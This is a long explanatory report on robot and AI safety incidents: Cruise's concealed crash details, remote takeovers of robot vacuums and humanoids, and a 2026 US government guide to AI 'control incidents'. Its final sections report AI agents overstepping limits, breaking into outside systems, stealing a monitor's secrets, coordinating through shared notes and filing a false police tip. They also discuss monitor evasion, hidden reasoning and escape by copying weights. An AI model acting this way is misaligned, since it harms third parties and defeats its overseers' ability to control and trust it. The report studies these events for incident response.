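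The federal penalty covered all of Cruise's past crash reports, not only the two on this collision, and NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024) released the company from further civil penalties over them. In the order, Cruise said it had reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details to four, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The order also required two years of extra supervision, with reports every 90 days on the number of cars in each area, software updates, traffic violations and the company's safety measures.

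The lost business cost Cruise far more than any of these payments, but nobody can reliably say how much of that loss came from the car's behaviour and how much from the missing information. The DMV cited both in its suspension order and did not say whether either alone would have been enough. If Cruise had described the dragging on 3 October, the DMV might still have suspended it, perhaps sooner. But the suspension might have been shorter, since Cruise had a software remedy within a month and would not also have had to win back the department's trust. Officials said in meetings before the suspension that Cruise had misled them, which suggests that the concealment made matters worse.

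GM had already reduced its plans for self-driving cars by January 2024 (Fortune, 2024). In December 2024 it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. The collision and the concealment had weakened Cruise by then, but GM might have withdrawn anyway.

### When stopping is the danger

Cruise's software tried to pull the car over after a collision because a car stopped in traffic is also dangerous. Other drivers may hit it, and it may block an ambulance. California requires a driverless car to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a low-risk state that it enters when its driving system fails. The safest state depends on the situation. On 2 October the car should have stayed where it was, but a car that is in a fire engine's path when a sensor fails should move out of the way.

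Before the collision, San Francisco had argued that driverless cars had impeded emergency crews more than 50 times by 7 August 2023, in an application published by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2023). Some had driven over fire hoses or entered active emergency scenes. The figure covers driverless cars in general, not only Cruise's, and the city had an interest in presenting a strong case because it was trying to overturn Cruise's approval to expand.

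Cruise ranked faults in a single car on a five-level scale. At the two lowest levels, the car could finish its trip. With a more serious fault, it had to pull over or slow to a stop away from junctions and other risky places. If the main driving system failed completely, it stopped quickly in its own lane. At the three highest levels, a crew then had to collect the car. This works for occasional breakdowns, but a fault that affects hundreds of cars would leave most of them waiting for the same few crews.

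In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and cars run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, stopped and blocked streets. The cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that a queue formed. Waymo suspended its service and restarted it the next day. It then changed the software to give the cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions with less delay.

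Suppose a power cut makes 300 cars ask for help at once, and ten remote workers need 30 seconds for each request. Together they answer 20 requests a minute, so the last car waits 15 minutes. If the same requests arrived evenly over three hours, fewer than two would come in each minute, and the cars would hardly wait at all. A team that seems more than large enough on an ordinary day can therefore be far too small in a power cut.

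Doubling the staff would cut the longest wait to seven and a half minutes. Changing the software so that nine in ten cars could proceed alone would cut it to 90 seconds. The software change is cheaper and more effective, but it removes a human check when the traffic lights are out and other drivers may be behaving unpredictably. The company would need to test those crossings thoroughly first.

A long queue can also affect people outside the cars. After the Cruise collision, rescuers told a remote operator several times, through the car, to keep it from moving. If hundreds of cars are waiting for the same operators, a firefighter with someone trapped under a car may get no answer. Emergency calls therefore need their own line or must go to the front of the queue.

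When a company finds a dangerous fault, ordering every car to halt at once is the fastest way to contain it, but this could block roads across a city. For most faults, Cruise's rule for a car with a minor safety problem would be a better model for the fleet. Each car would finish its trip, accept no new passengers and return to its depot. An immediate halt makes sense only if driving on is more dangerous than stopping in the road, for instance when the brakes may fail or an intruder may be steering. The company also has to protect the halt command, because anyone who gained the power to send it could block the streets on purpose.

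## Home and humanoid robots open to remote takeover

In May 2024 strangers took control of several Ecovacs robot vacuums in American homes and shouted abuse through the speakers. This was a compromise, like the Drift breach. Researchers have since shown that flaws in DJI's Romo vacuum, Shark's vacuums, Energize Lab's companion robots and Unitree's G1 humanoid could have allowed a takeover. No public evidence shows that criminals used any of those flaws against owners.

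Most of these robots receive commands through their maker's servers. Anyone who gains the ability to send these commands may reach every robot at once, just as one command can halt a fleet of robotaxis. A robot vacuum is too small to do much damage by hitting someone, but it may have a camera, a microphone and a map of the home. A humanoid also has motors strong enough to hurt people.

### Abuse through Ecovacs vacuums

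Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard something like a "broken-up radio signal" with snippets of a voice coming from his Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuum. He reset it, but the voice came back and sounded like a teenager yelling racial slurs, according to Digital Trends. Swenson switched the vacuum off and moved it to the garage. He had kept it in a room where his youngest children took showers, and he worried about what its camera might have recorded.

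On the same day, someone used another X2 to chase a dog around a home in Los Angeles while shouting abuse through it. Five days later, a vacuum in El Paso broadcast racial slurs at its owners until they unplugged it, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*. The Australian broadcaster ABC News reported these cases in October 2024, about five months after they happened. ABC could not establish how many vacuums the intruders took over.

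Ecovacs blamed a "credential stuffing event", in which attackers try passwords stolen from one service on another in case people have reused them, according to techyes' *Hackers took over robovacs to chase pets and yell slurs* (2024). But PC Gamer reports that the abuse continued after Swenson had changed his Ecovacs password. A new password should shut out an intruder who knows only the old one, so either Ecovacs let the intruder stay logged in after the change or the intruder had another way in.

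Security researcher Dennis Giese had already told Ecovacs in December 2023 that someone could take over its robots through Bluetooth and reach their cameras and microphones. Researchers had also warned the company about significant flaws in its app, according to Android Authority (2024). ABC News used Giese's discovery to take control of a vacuum with its owner's permission. Ecovacs had still not fixed the flaw by then, about ten months after Giese's warning, according to Bitdefender's *Your robot vacuum cleaner might be spying on you*.

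The Bluetooth flaw may have had nothing to do with the takeovers in May. An attacker has to be near the robot to use it, so it doesn't easily explain incidents in Minnesota and Los Angeles on the same day. But the warnings should have made Ecovacs slower to blame the whole problem on customers' passwords.

### One customer's access to 7,000 vacuums

In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to build an app for driving his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. DJI's servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, Fortune (2026) reported. He could have watched their live video, listened through their microphones and drawn floor plans of strangers' homes. According to DroneXL (2026), the fault was on DJI's server, which verified that he was a customer but did not limit his access to his own robots.

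DJI did not answer Azdoufal's many emails until journalists became involved, according to Money.bg's *Как един потребител без да иска се превърна в "Големия брат"*. A company spokeswoman then said the problem was solved, while Azdoufal was showing reporters from The Verge that it was not. DJI later acknowledged a "backend permission validation issue", which it said had created a "theoretical potential" for strangers to see live video, although Azdoufal had already demonstrated that they could.

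DJI repaired the main fault with two updates, which it installed automatically on 8 and 10 February. It told The Verge that it had already been working on a fix before the flaw became public, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. The speed of the repair is consistent with that claim, but outsiders cannot check it. If the claim is true, DJI knew that its customers' cameras were exposed and left the service running while it prepared the updates. It could have switched off remote video for everyone until the updates were ready, and owners would have briefly lost one feature.

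The February updates left other flaws unfixed. One allowed access to a vacuum's video without its security PIN. Journalists thought another was too dangerous to describe before DJI fixed it. PC Gamer's *Guy accidentally takes command of 7,000 robots* reported that DJI promised to fix the remaining flaws "within weeks". DJI fixed the PIN flaw by late February, but a broader system upgrade was still to come when DroneXL reported on the case on 11 March.

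DJI confirmed that it had paid a researcher $30,000 for a single discovery, but did not name the researcher or say what the discovery was. Azdoufal showed The Verge an email about the payment. Many companies offer such rewards, known as bug bounties, if researchers report flaws privately and wait for a repair. Azdoufal admitted that he had not followed those rules and said he only wanted the flaws fixed.

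### Four months to change Shark's permissions

A researcher publishing as tokay0 found a similar fault in SharkNinja vacuums. Each vacuum carries a digital certificate, a file that proves its identity to the company's cloud service. On some models, the certificate also let its holder send commands to other people's Shark vacuums in the same region of Amazon's cloud. He tested this only on vacuums he had bought, using one vacuum's certificate to take control of another and watch its camera feed while it drove around.

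In one region, tokay0 counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers in 24 hours, and 673,816 of those vacuums sent replies suggesting they would obey such commands. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026) says that he observed these vacuums but did not test them or take them over. An attacker would have needed physical access to one suitable vacuum. Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* considers this a significant barrier, but an attacker could buy one.

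The dates up to 13 July come from tokay0's account of his dealings with the company.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | tokay0 contacts SharkNinja |
| 11 March | He sends the details |
| 12 March | SharkNinja confirms that it has them |
| 27 April | It says the report is under review |
| 3 July | It promises to send a completion date by 10 July |
| 13 July | Having heard nothing more, tokay0 publishes |
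| 20 July | SharkNinja repairs the flaw on its servers |

SharkNinja repaired the flaw 131 days after it received the details and seven days after publication. The repair work itself probably didn't cause the delay, since Amazon's guidance describes how a customer can replace a faulty permission for every certificate that uses it, without touching the devices. SharkNinja may have been close to finishing in early July, but it had told tokay0 too little for him to know. He also says the company played down how serious the flaw was.

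SharkNinja had two earlier chances to find the mistake. Amazon offers an automatic check that flags this kind of permission as critical. The second vacuum, which ran much newer software, also had a certificate with the correct limits, although it still accepted commands sent with the older certificate. tokay0 inferred that the company had corrected the permissions for newer machines but not for older ones.

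The company's policy asks researchers to stay silent until it confirms a repair or gives written permission to publish, and promises them regular updates in return. This arrangement is reasonable if both sides keep to it, because publishing too early exposes owners who cannot protect themselves. But if a researcher waits indefinitely, those owners remain exposed without knowing it. tokay0 compromised by describing the flaw while it was still open but withholding his programs.

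### Energize Lab did not answer

Energize Lab makes Eiliko, a talking desktop robot. The company's servers in Beijing turn the owner's speech into text, pass it to an Alibaba language model, and send back a spoken reply. Azdoufal bought an Eiliko in the summer of 2026 and found that some of these servers did not require authentication, according to Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats*. A stranger could read conversations and change the instructions that gave a robot its personality.

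The Verge tested this with Azdoufal's help. One of its reporters bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes the next day, and Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes. After he altered the robot's memory, it began using the wrong name for the reporter, said that both parents had been killed in a crash and argued that the Earth is flat. It still warned against getting into a stranger's car, but in a later test it gave sexually explicit commands. Azdoufal said an attacker could make such changes across the whole fleet at once, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026).

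The Verge reported 68,000 active robots and 13 million exposed conversations. Cybernews, working from Azdoufal's report, gives 61,500 to 68,000 robots active within the past year and about 8.3 million conversations stored as readable text. Both mention more than 31,000 profiles of children. The company also kept short sound recordings that it had promised in its privacy policy to delete after processing, according to Clubic's *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé*.

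iXBT's *Исследователь взломал систему роботов Eiliko, получив доступ к 13 млн разговоров* (2026) reported that The Verge spent more than a month trying to reach Energize Lab through ten email addresses and LinkedIn, and that Azdoufal had been trying for longer. The company had not replied by mid-October. The Verge published its report while the flaws were still unfixed, and it was the only warning owners were likely to get. Azdoufal advised owners to share nothing sensitive and to consider turning off cloud chat, since changing their passwords would not fix the servers.

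Azdoufal also found that attackers had put malicious software on an Energize Lab server in March 2026, getting in through a Pakistani college's website on the same server. He thought they were "one permission check away" from replacing the robots' built-in software, but found no sign that they had done so. The break-in makes the company's silence more worrying, because an attacker who could send out a false update might keep control of the robots even after someone had cleaned the server.

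### Unitree repaired its servers first

On 27 August 2026, security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways to take full control of Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid. Both reached the computer that runs the robot's motors, cameras and speakers. One began over Bluetooth, and the robot accepted the first messages without being paired with the sender. Laflamme also showed that a hijacked G1 could attack another one in Bluetooth range, but he tried this with only two robots in the same room, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026).

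The Bluetooth attack needed the robot's secret key. Unitree's cloud service would give that key to anyone with an account, without checking who owned the robot. The company added an ownership check in July, before Laflamme published. An attacker would now need access to the account linked to the robot, or a key obtained before the fix.

The remaining flaws were in the robot's firmware (its built-in software), and Unitree had to fix them on each machine. On 28 August, The Hacker News reported in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) that it could find no version that Unitree's guidance confirmed as fixed. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Laflamme says Unitree released firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, but he has not tested it. Owners who read about the flaws in the first days therefore could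 not tell whether updating would protect them.

Laflamme praised Unitree's security team for answering quickly. Modern Robotics & A.I. puts his reward at $6,700, while Fakti.bg's *Serious security flaw in humanoid robots could lead to a “machine uprising”* gives $5,000. But when a team led by Víctor Mayoral-Vilches told Unitree about a Bluetooth flaw in the G1 in 2025, the company stopped replying after a first exchange (Piacente, 2026, *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad*). Laboratories and some police departments were already using the robot. Unitree issued a statement after the flaw became public, and IEEE RAS added it to *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) on 29 September.

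That flaw also affected the Go2 robot dog and the H1 and B2 models because they shared the same firmware, according to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (*CVE-2025-35027*). Qu, Xu and Xiao then reported, in their conference talk *Skynet Starter Kit*, a flaw in Unitree's cloud management that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. Unitree had therefore been warned about both its Bluetooth connections and its cloud service before Laflamme found new flaws in each. Its handling of reports had improved by 2026, but an outsider still found these flaws before the company did.

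### Why a server-side repair protects every robot

When a robot takes commands through its maker's server, the maker can block a command there before it reaches the robot. A single rule change on the server applies to every machine, including old ones and those whose owners never install updates. This let SharkNinja protect its vacuums on 20 July without owners doing anything. Owners could not make the repair themselves, so until then their only protection was to disconnect the vacuum from Wi-Fi and lose its app, schedule and maps.

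Bluetooth commands go straight from a nearby phone or computer to the robot, so the maker cannot block them from its server. Instead, it has to write and test new firmware for each affected model so that the robot rejects the commands. Every robot then has to be switched on, connected and updated. Some will be in storage for months, and others belong to laboratories that put off updates for fear of disturbing their experiments. A flaw may therefore persist in part of the fleet long after the maker has announced a fix.

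| Robot | Maker's first known response | Repair | What owners had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo | February 2026, after press contact | Updates on 8 and 10 February; PIN flaw by late February | Nothing for the first two |
| Shark vacuums | 12 March 2026 | Server on 20 July | Nothing |
| Unitree G1 EDU | July 2026 or earlier | Server in July; firmware on 1 September | Install the firmware |
| Eiliko | None by mid-October 2026 | None known by mid-October | Avoid or turn off cloud chat |

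A server-side repair has limits too. It cannot take back a floor plan, Wi-Fi password or key that someone has already copied, so a G1 key obtained before July remained useful. It may also leave a weakness in the robot. The new permissions would not remove the Shark vacuums' built-in function for running commands sent through the cloud, and anyone who broke into SharkNinja's own cloud account might still be able to use it. The company would be wise to remove or restrict that function in a later update.

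Flaws that require local access can be just as serious in larger machines. Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, has warned about the Vision 60, a Ghost Robotics robot dog used by armed forces. According to INCIBE, anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network could steer it, watch its cameras and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. Another flaw could let an attacker lock out the real operator. INCIBE's advisory lists no solution so far.

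In December 2026 a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, with help from the security company VicOne, published a database of known flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. The group confirmed repairs for only 127 of the 255 flaws specific to robots (49.8%), compared with 90% of those in AI software. Physical machines are difficult to update, which may explain part of the gap. The figure for robots would also be too low if makers repaired flaws without announcing it, because the group counted only repairs it could confirm.

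### What makers could know about earlier misuse

Swenson knew that someone had taken over his vacuum because the intruder shouted at him. An intruder who only watched and listened might have gone unnoticed for months. Complaints from owners are therefore a poor measure of how often strangers get in, and a lack of complaints does not show that nobody has exploited a flaw.

Server records are better evidence. If a maker keeps them in enough detail, it can search for one customer's login reading video from hundreds of homes, or one vacuum's certificate sending commands to thousands of others. SharkNinja was in a position to do this after March. In its statement to Vacuum Wars for *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026), updated on 24 July, the company said it had "completely addressed the identified vulnerability". In the statement as reported, it did not tell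 owners whether anyone had already used the flaw.

The maker may have no record of a Bluetooth attack, because the attack doesn't have to pass through its servers. The robot may keep a log, but an attacker with full control can delete or alter it. Requests for keys went through Unitree's cloud, so the company could have checked which accounts requested keys for robots they did not own, but not what someone with a key later did near the robot.

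There is no public sign that any of the five makers wrote to all owners of its products about these flaws. DJI and SharkNinja are known to have given journalists explanations, but three days after tokay0 published, SharkNinja had published nothing itself. An owner whose vacuum had stored a Wi-Fi password in readable form had a reason to change it, even after the server was safe. Someone whose camera had been open to strangers might also have wanted to know, even if there was nothing left to do. Automatic repairs make it tempting for makers to say nothing, because owners have no update to install.

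### Rewards for researchers, but no known recall

None of the five cases appears to have led to a recall, a fine or compensation for owners. The known payments went to researchers. Cruise had to recall 950 cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian, but makers of home robots could fix a serious flaw, or leave it unfixed, without a comparable public declaration. EU product security rules may make that harder.

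Owners would also have trouble proving a loss. Few could show that a stranger had watched them, and the company holds the records that might show whether it happened. Swenson had direct evidence of an intrusion, but Ecovacs partly blamed customers' passwords.

The US restricted some of these products for reasons other than particular incidents. The Federal Communications Commission barred imports of new DJI drone models after years of concern about national security, and DJI sued in the same month that Azdoufal found the Romo flaw. In 2026, the commission also banned foreign-made robot vacuums. Manufacturers can apply for an exemption, but Consumer Reports points out that the process includes no questions about cybersecurity. A company could get permission to sell a vacuum without explaining how it controls access to the camera through its servers.

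## The US government's ten practices and plans for worse cases

On 16 October 2026, after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged break-ins by their agents, the US government published ten voluntary practices for handling control incidents. They appear in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA collects foreign intelligence and helps to protect military networks. The document is mainly for developers that train and test agents, so it offers little to the owner of a hijacked robot vacuum.

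"Super intelligence", or SI, is the US administration's official term for artificial intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order tells government agencies to use the term in official communications. Elsewhere it usually means a machine far more capable than any human, but the agencies are writing about AI agents that already exist.

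### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise an operator's limits. Those limits are the policies, controls and security measures that define the agent's task or keep people in charge of the agent. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. An incident can happen during development, testing or everyday use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

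The limits can be implicit, so the definition can apply even if the operator never wrote a rule down. For example, Anthropic had not forbidden its model to submit forms when the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, but the company plainly did not want it to invent a witness statement in a real case. However, the words "implicit" and "significant" are open to argument, and a company judging its own agent has an interest in reading them narrowly.

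A near-miss is an event that was not a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If Anthropic had discovered that its test machines were online before Claude attacked anyone, the faulty connection would have been a near-miss.

The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. The attack on Hugging Face was both, but an agent could also cause a control incident without hacking anything, for instance by making an unauthorised payment or moving a machine's physical parts.

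Under this definition, OpenAI probably had a control incident by late May 2026, when its staff saw the first warning signs. The agencies want companies to write down in advance the signs of a control incident and a scale of severity. With such a list, the on-call staff who let a test continue on 27 June would have had a standard for judging the alert.

### Ten practices in five stages

| Stage | Practices |
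|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Build the organisation's and staff's readiness to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Test and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence; 6. Reduce and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify the government; 10. Share information publicly |

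The stages are close to NIST's existing response cycle, and much of the advice is ordinary computer security. The newer advice is based on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The agencies therefore advise operators to give an agent only the access its task needs, send its network traffic through a monitored gateway and, where possible, use each computing environment once and then discard it. OpenAI's agents could leave notes for one another because many tests shared one server. The agencies also recommend telling agents clearly where their task ends, which Anthropic had failed to do in its hacking tests.

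To detect trouble, a company should watch the model, the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), the computer it runs on and the network. It can also plant canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone where it should not. The agencies advise companies to attack their own monitors in tests and to assume that a model's output may contain an exploit aimed at the monitor. Text written by the agent might mislead a monitor that is itself a language model.

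In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers had come to depend almost entirely on AI systems to watch and restrain the models they test, and that there was too much data for people to read. The agencies warn against relying on AI alone. Blocking a network connection protects outsiders even if nobody reads the transcripts.

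The agencies also want independent auditors to assess a company's controls and monitoring. According to Johnson, critics think Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on small research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established incident response firms. Those firms know how to trace an intruder through a network, whereas METR and Redwood's researchers can analyze AI agents' reasoning, which is how they worked out why the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

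### When to shut agents down

The agencies recommend that companies decide in advance what will trigger a shutdown. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists the triggers as unintended activity, a failure of the controls, and monitors that go down or are tampered with. Stopping agents when a monitor fails makes sense even though they may have done nothing wrong, because until staff investigate, they may be unable to tell whether the monitor crashed or an agent disabled it. A company with this rule would also have little reason to start a test without monitors, as OpenAI did with ExploitGym.

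A shutdown should cover more than the agent that caused the alarm. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an analysis by lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, describes a practice of automatically stopping affected runs and pausing similar agents. The company should then cancel any credentials the agents reached, rebuild the compromised environments, and remove hidden channels and code that would let an agent back in. OpenAI's repair in early July concentrated on one server, and agents were soon online again.

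OpenAI's 30-minute rule still depends on a person to pause the activity. The agencies want companies to build systems that enforce their shutdown policies automatically. Such systems would respond faster at night, but each false alarm would interrupt an expensive training run or test. Pausing the work first costs less than ending it because the company can resume after a false alarm.

The agencies also want executives more closely involved in decisions to pause and restart. They advise that training, tests or deployments start or resume only when senior leaders consider the risk acceptable. Having to wait for an executive before pausing would slow containment, but a few hours' delay before restarting does no harm to outsiders. One risk assessment can cover several runs, which saves time but could miss a danger that arises in only one of them.

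### What evidence to keep

A company should preserve the model's weights, the versions saved during training, the test environment and the network logs, as far as investigators need them. It should also keep a record of the actions its controls blocked, because these may reveal what an agent was trying to do. The logs should have reliable timestamps and be protected against tampering so that investigators can reconstruct each agent's actions and reasoning.

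These instructions favour quarantining a dangerous model over deleting it. Even with the model's weights, investigators may struggle to reproduce an incident because an agent can act differently each time it runs, so they also need the original logs.

The agencies recommend that people verify the most important facts and that models from a different family check the analysis. The AI agent Anthropic used for the first search of its records missed a fourth break-in. A model from the same family as the agent under investigation might also share that agent's blind spots.

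Storing and searching so much evidence is expensive, as OpenAI found when it went through its old records. Transcripts may also contain personal information that privacy law would normally require a company to delete. The lawyers writing in National Law Review advise companies to settle such conflicts before an incident. They also suggest that lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, so that legal privilege can protect the findings from disclosure in court. This could discourage the sharing that the agencies want, although Cruise benefited from publishing its law firm's report.

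### Conditions for restarting

Before agents resume, a company should rebuild the system from weights, code and settings that it has verified. It should fix the weaknesses the agent exploited, or report them if they are in someone else's software. It should then check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanism all work, record who decided to restart, and state what risk remains.

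At a minimum, the company should confirm that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. It should also let new agents look for their own ways out, as OpenAI did before its October restart.

An incident during training needs extra care because the training may continue to shape the model. The agencies call their approach "training-safe recovery", meaning that the repair should neither reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. If a developer penalises an agent for writing that it plans to break into a server, the agent may stop breaking into servers, or it may only stop writing about it. In the second case, the developer has damaged its best warning system, while the monitor's results appear to improve.

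### Telling victims, officials and the public

The eighth practice is to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those it used only as a route to another target. This would cover the Modal customer whose application OpenAI's agents broke into before they reached Hugging Face. The developer should also give the victims' incident responders a timeline and transcripts. These can help because the developer knows what its agent tried, while the victim's own logs may show only part of the activity.

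The agencies also want developers to set up a way to receive incident reports from outsiders. This helps only if the victim can tell whose agent was involved, which Hugging Face could not do.

Companies should first make any reports to the government that the law requires. They can then voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and a similar centre at the NSA. The voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not just on which system it damaged. The reasons may take longest to establish. Anthropic partly withdrew its first explanation within two months, so an early report should mark the cause as provisional.

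Reports of near-misses could be especially valuable where developers share suppliers. If one of the four developers affected by Irregular's faulty test setup had reported it before an agent got out, the others could have checked their own tests.

The last practice is to share details with the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible". The agencies encourage openness but don't specify a number of days, so their wording would not settle a dispute about a particular delay. A company could argue, as OpenAI did about the Medicare breach, that it needed more facts first.

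### Whom the practices leave out

The agencies say the practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but "may also apply" to deployers, meaning companies that use such agents. CISA's description, quoted by The Vanguard USA, is narrower and emphasises unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. But in a press release on 20 October, the NSA (2026) strongly encouraged all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices. A hospital or bank reading these descriptions could reasonably be unsure whether it was expected to adopt them.

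The definition has a larger gap in how it treats hijacked agents. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, the agencies count the action as instructed. They treat a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way. Neither kind of hijacking can be the primary cause of a control incident, so the destructive command in Amazon Q falls outside the definition.

The distinction is sound because a developer dealing with a hijacked agent has to find the attacker and close the way in, whereas a developer whose agent acted without instructions also has to examine how it trained the model. Combining the two would make it harder to count how often agents exceed their limits unprompted. Many early steps are the same in both cases, however, such as cancelling the agent's credentials and keeping its logs.

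The NSA's press release describes control incidents as significant actions with real-world effects that are "outside of the user's intent". This description would also cover hijackings, because a hijacked agent acts against its user's intent. The document's definition excludes most hijackings but includes incidents with no effect outside the company. Staff should use the document's definition because it is more precise, and explain any departure from it in their reports.

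Events are also harder to classify when agents act on each other's suggestions. An agent in the Hugging Face attack might have acted on a suggestion that another OpenAI agent had left on the message board. Neither OpenAI nor an outside attacker made that suggestion, so the action seems to count as uninstructed. But if an outsider had planted the first message, some of the agents that followed it would have been passing on an attacker's instruction without identifying it as one. Investigators would have to trace the suggestion to its origin before they could classify the event.

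The Mitiga executive who counted more than 80 incidents argues in TechRadar that the agencies wrote for the wrong people. By his account, about half of the incidents affected an outside party, and none of those victims was training or testing an agent at the time. He also objects that the four layers the agencies tell companies to monitor do not include identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions an agent uses to act in another organisation's systems.

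He is right that victims get little guidance on their own response, though he also sells security services to such organisations. His criticism of the missing identity layer is somewhat overstated, because the agencies cover credential management and limits on access under other practices. He gives deployers practical advice, which is to keep logs that the agent cannot reach and write notice requirements into contracts with the agent's supplier. He also advises them to replay an incident against their own alarms before turning the agent back on, instead of accepting the supplier's assurance that it has fixed the model.

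Other documents offer some guidance for deployers and defenders. *AI Incident Response* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026), an industry framework, separates the responsibilities of a system's provider from those of its customer. In December, CISA issued guidance for organisations facing AI-driven attacks. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) lists government agencies and critical infrastructure among the targets. CISA's guidance covers the defender's role in an intrusion, which the October practices largely leave to the victim.

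### What NIST plans to add

NIST also plans to revise SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response, which now covers only cybersecurity incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice dated 2 November, announced Internal Report 8621, which sets out the findings of a May workshop with more than 400 participants. Besides agents' unintended actions, the report covers attacks on AI systems, misuse and malfunctions, which the October practices do not.

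MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says NIST is considering a revision in two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI. Part B, which NIST has not committed to writing, would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The Amazon Q incident would probably belong in Part A. GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's sexualised images would fit only in Part B, so a revision without it would omit two of the most widely publicised failures of AI products.

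The two parts would need different expertise. A security team can confirm a break-in by finding an account that should not exist, but it may need doctors to judge whether a chatbot's health advice is dangerous. Some harmful behaviour may also be what the developer intended, such as letting users edit photographs of strangers. A guide to malfunctions would have to specify when a complaint becomes an incident and who has the authority to decide.

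According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, deployers may not be able to contain an agent that can use several connected services by isolating one computer. Workshop participants therefore discussed containment based on an agent's permissions. For example, if an agent can read email, edit a customer database and make purchases, its operator might immediately revoke its database and purchasing permissions but leave its email access in place while investigating. The operator would need a list of all the agent's permissions, and leaving email access in place would be unsafe if the agent could use it to regain the others.

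The participants also wanted contracts to define suppliers' responsibilities and require suppliers to give notice of incidents. A customer often buys an AI service from a reseller that runs another company's model in a third company's cloud. Each company may hold part of the evidence and think another is responsible for warning the customer. NIST plans to work on how to divide these duties and to examine how its guidance on logs should change. Its guidance, like the ten practices, would not by itself compel a private company to act.

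### What developers have promised

OpenAI and Anthropic have published parts of their own response plans, mostly after incidents. The published parts include OpenAI's 30-minute rule and both companies' promises of earlier notice. Outsiders can check some of these commitments much more easily than others. A victim knows when a developer's warning arrived, but not whether the developer's staff paused a test within 30 minutes or ran a drill. An auditor with access to alert records could compare the time of each alert with the time of the pause. The comparison would have to include alerts that staff judged to be false alarms, because otherwise the company could publish a few quick responses and leave out alerts its staff had wrongly dismissed.

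A published plan also needs to cover a complete failure of the normal communication tools. OpenAI's agents stole secrets belonging to its security monitoring system during their July attack on the company's network. If agents or intruders took over the system that pages responders, a 30-minute deadline would be useless. Staff would need a separate way to reach one another and a shutdown mechanism that does not depend on the compromised network.

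### When the developer cannot stop an agent alone

OpenAI was able to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because it controlled the test runs. An agent that copied its model's weights to rented or stolen computers could keep running after its developer shut down the original. The developer could investigate and warn others, but someone else would have to shut down the copy. This helps explain why the agencies single out channels for copying weights and for running a model without monitoring.

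Cloud companies could give the most targeted help by suspending the accounts and machines an escaped AI system uses, but they would first have to find them. The developer might recognise its system from network traffic or the way it behaves, but would probably need the cloud company's records to find out which customer's account was running it. If the account belonged to a legitimate business that the system had broken into, suspending it would also stop that business's work.

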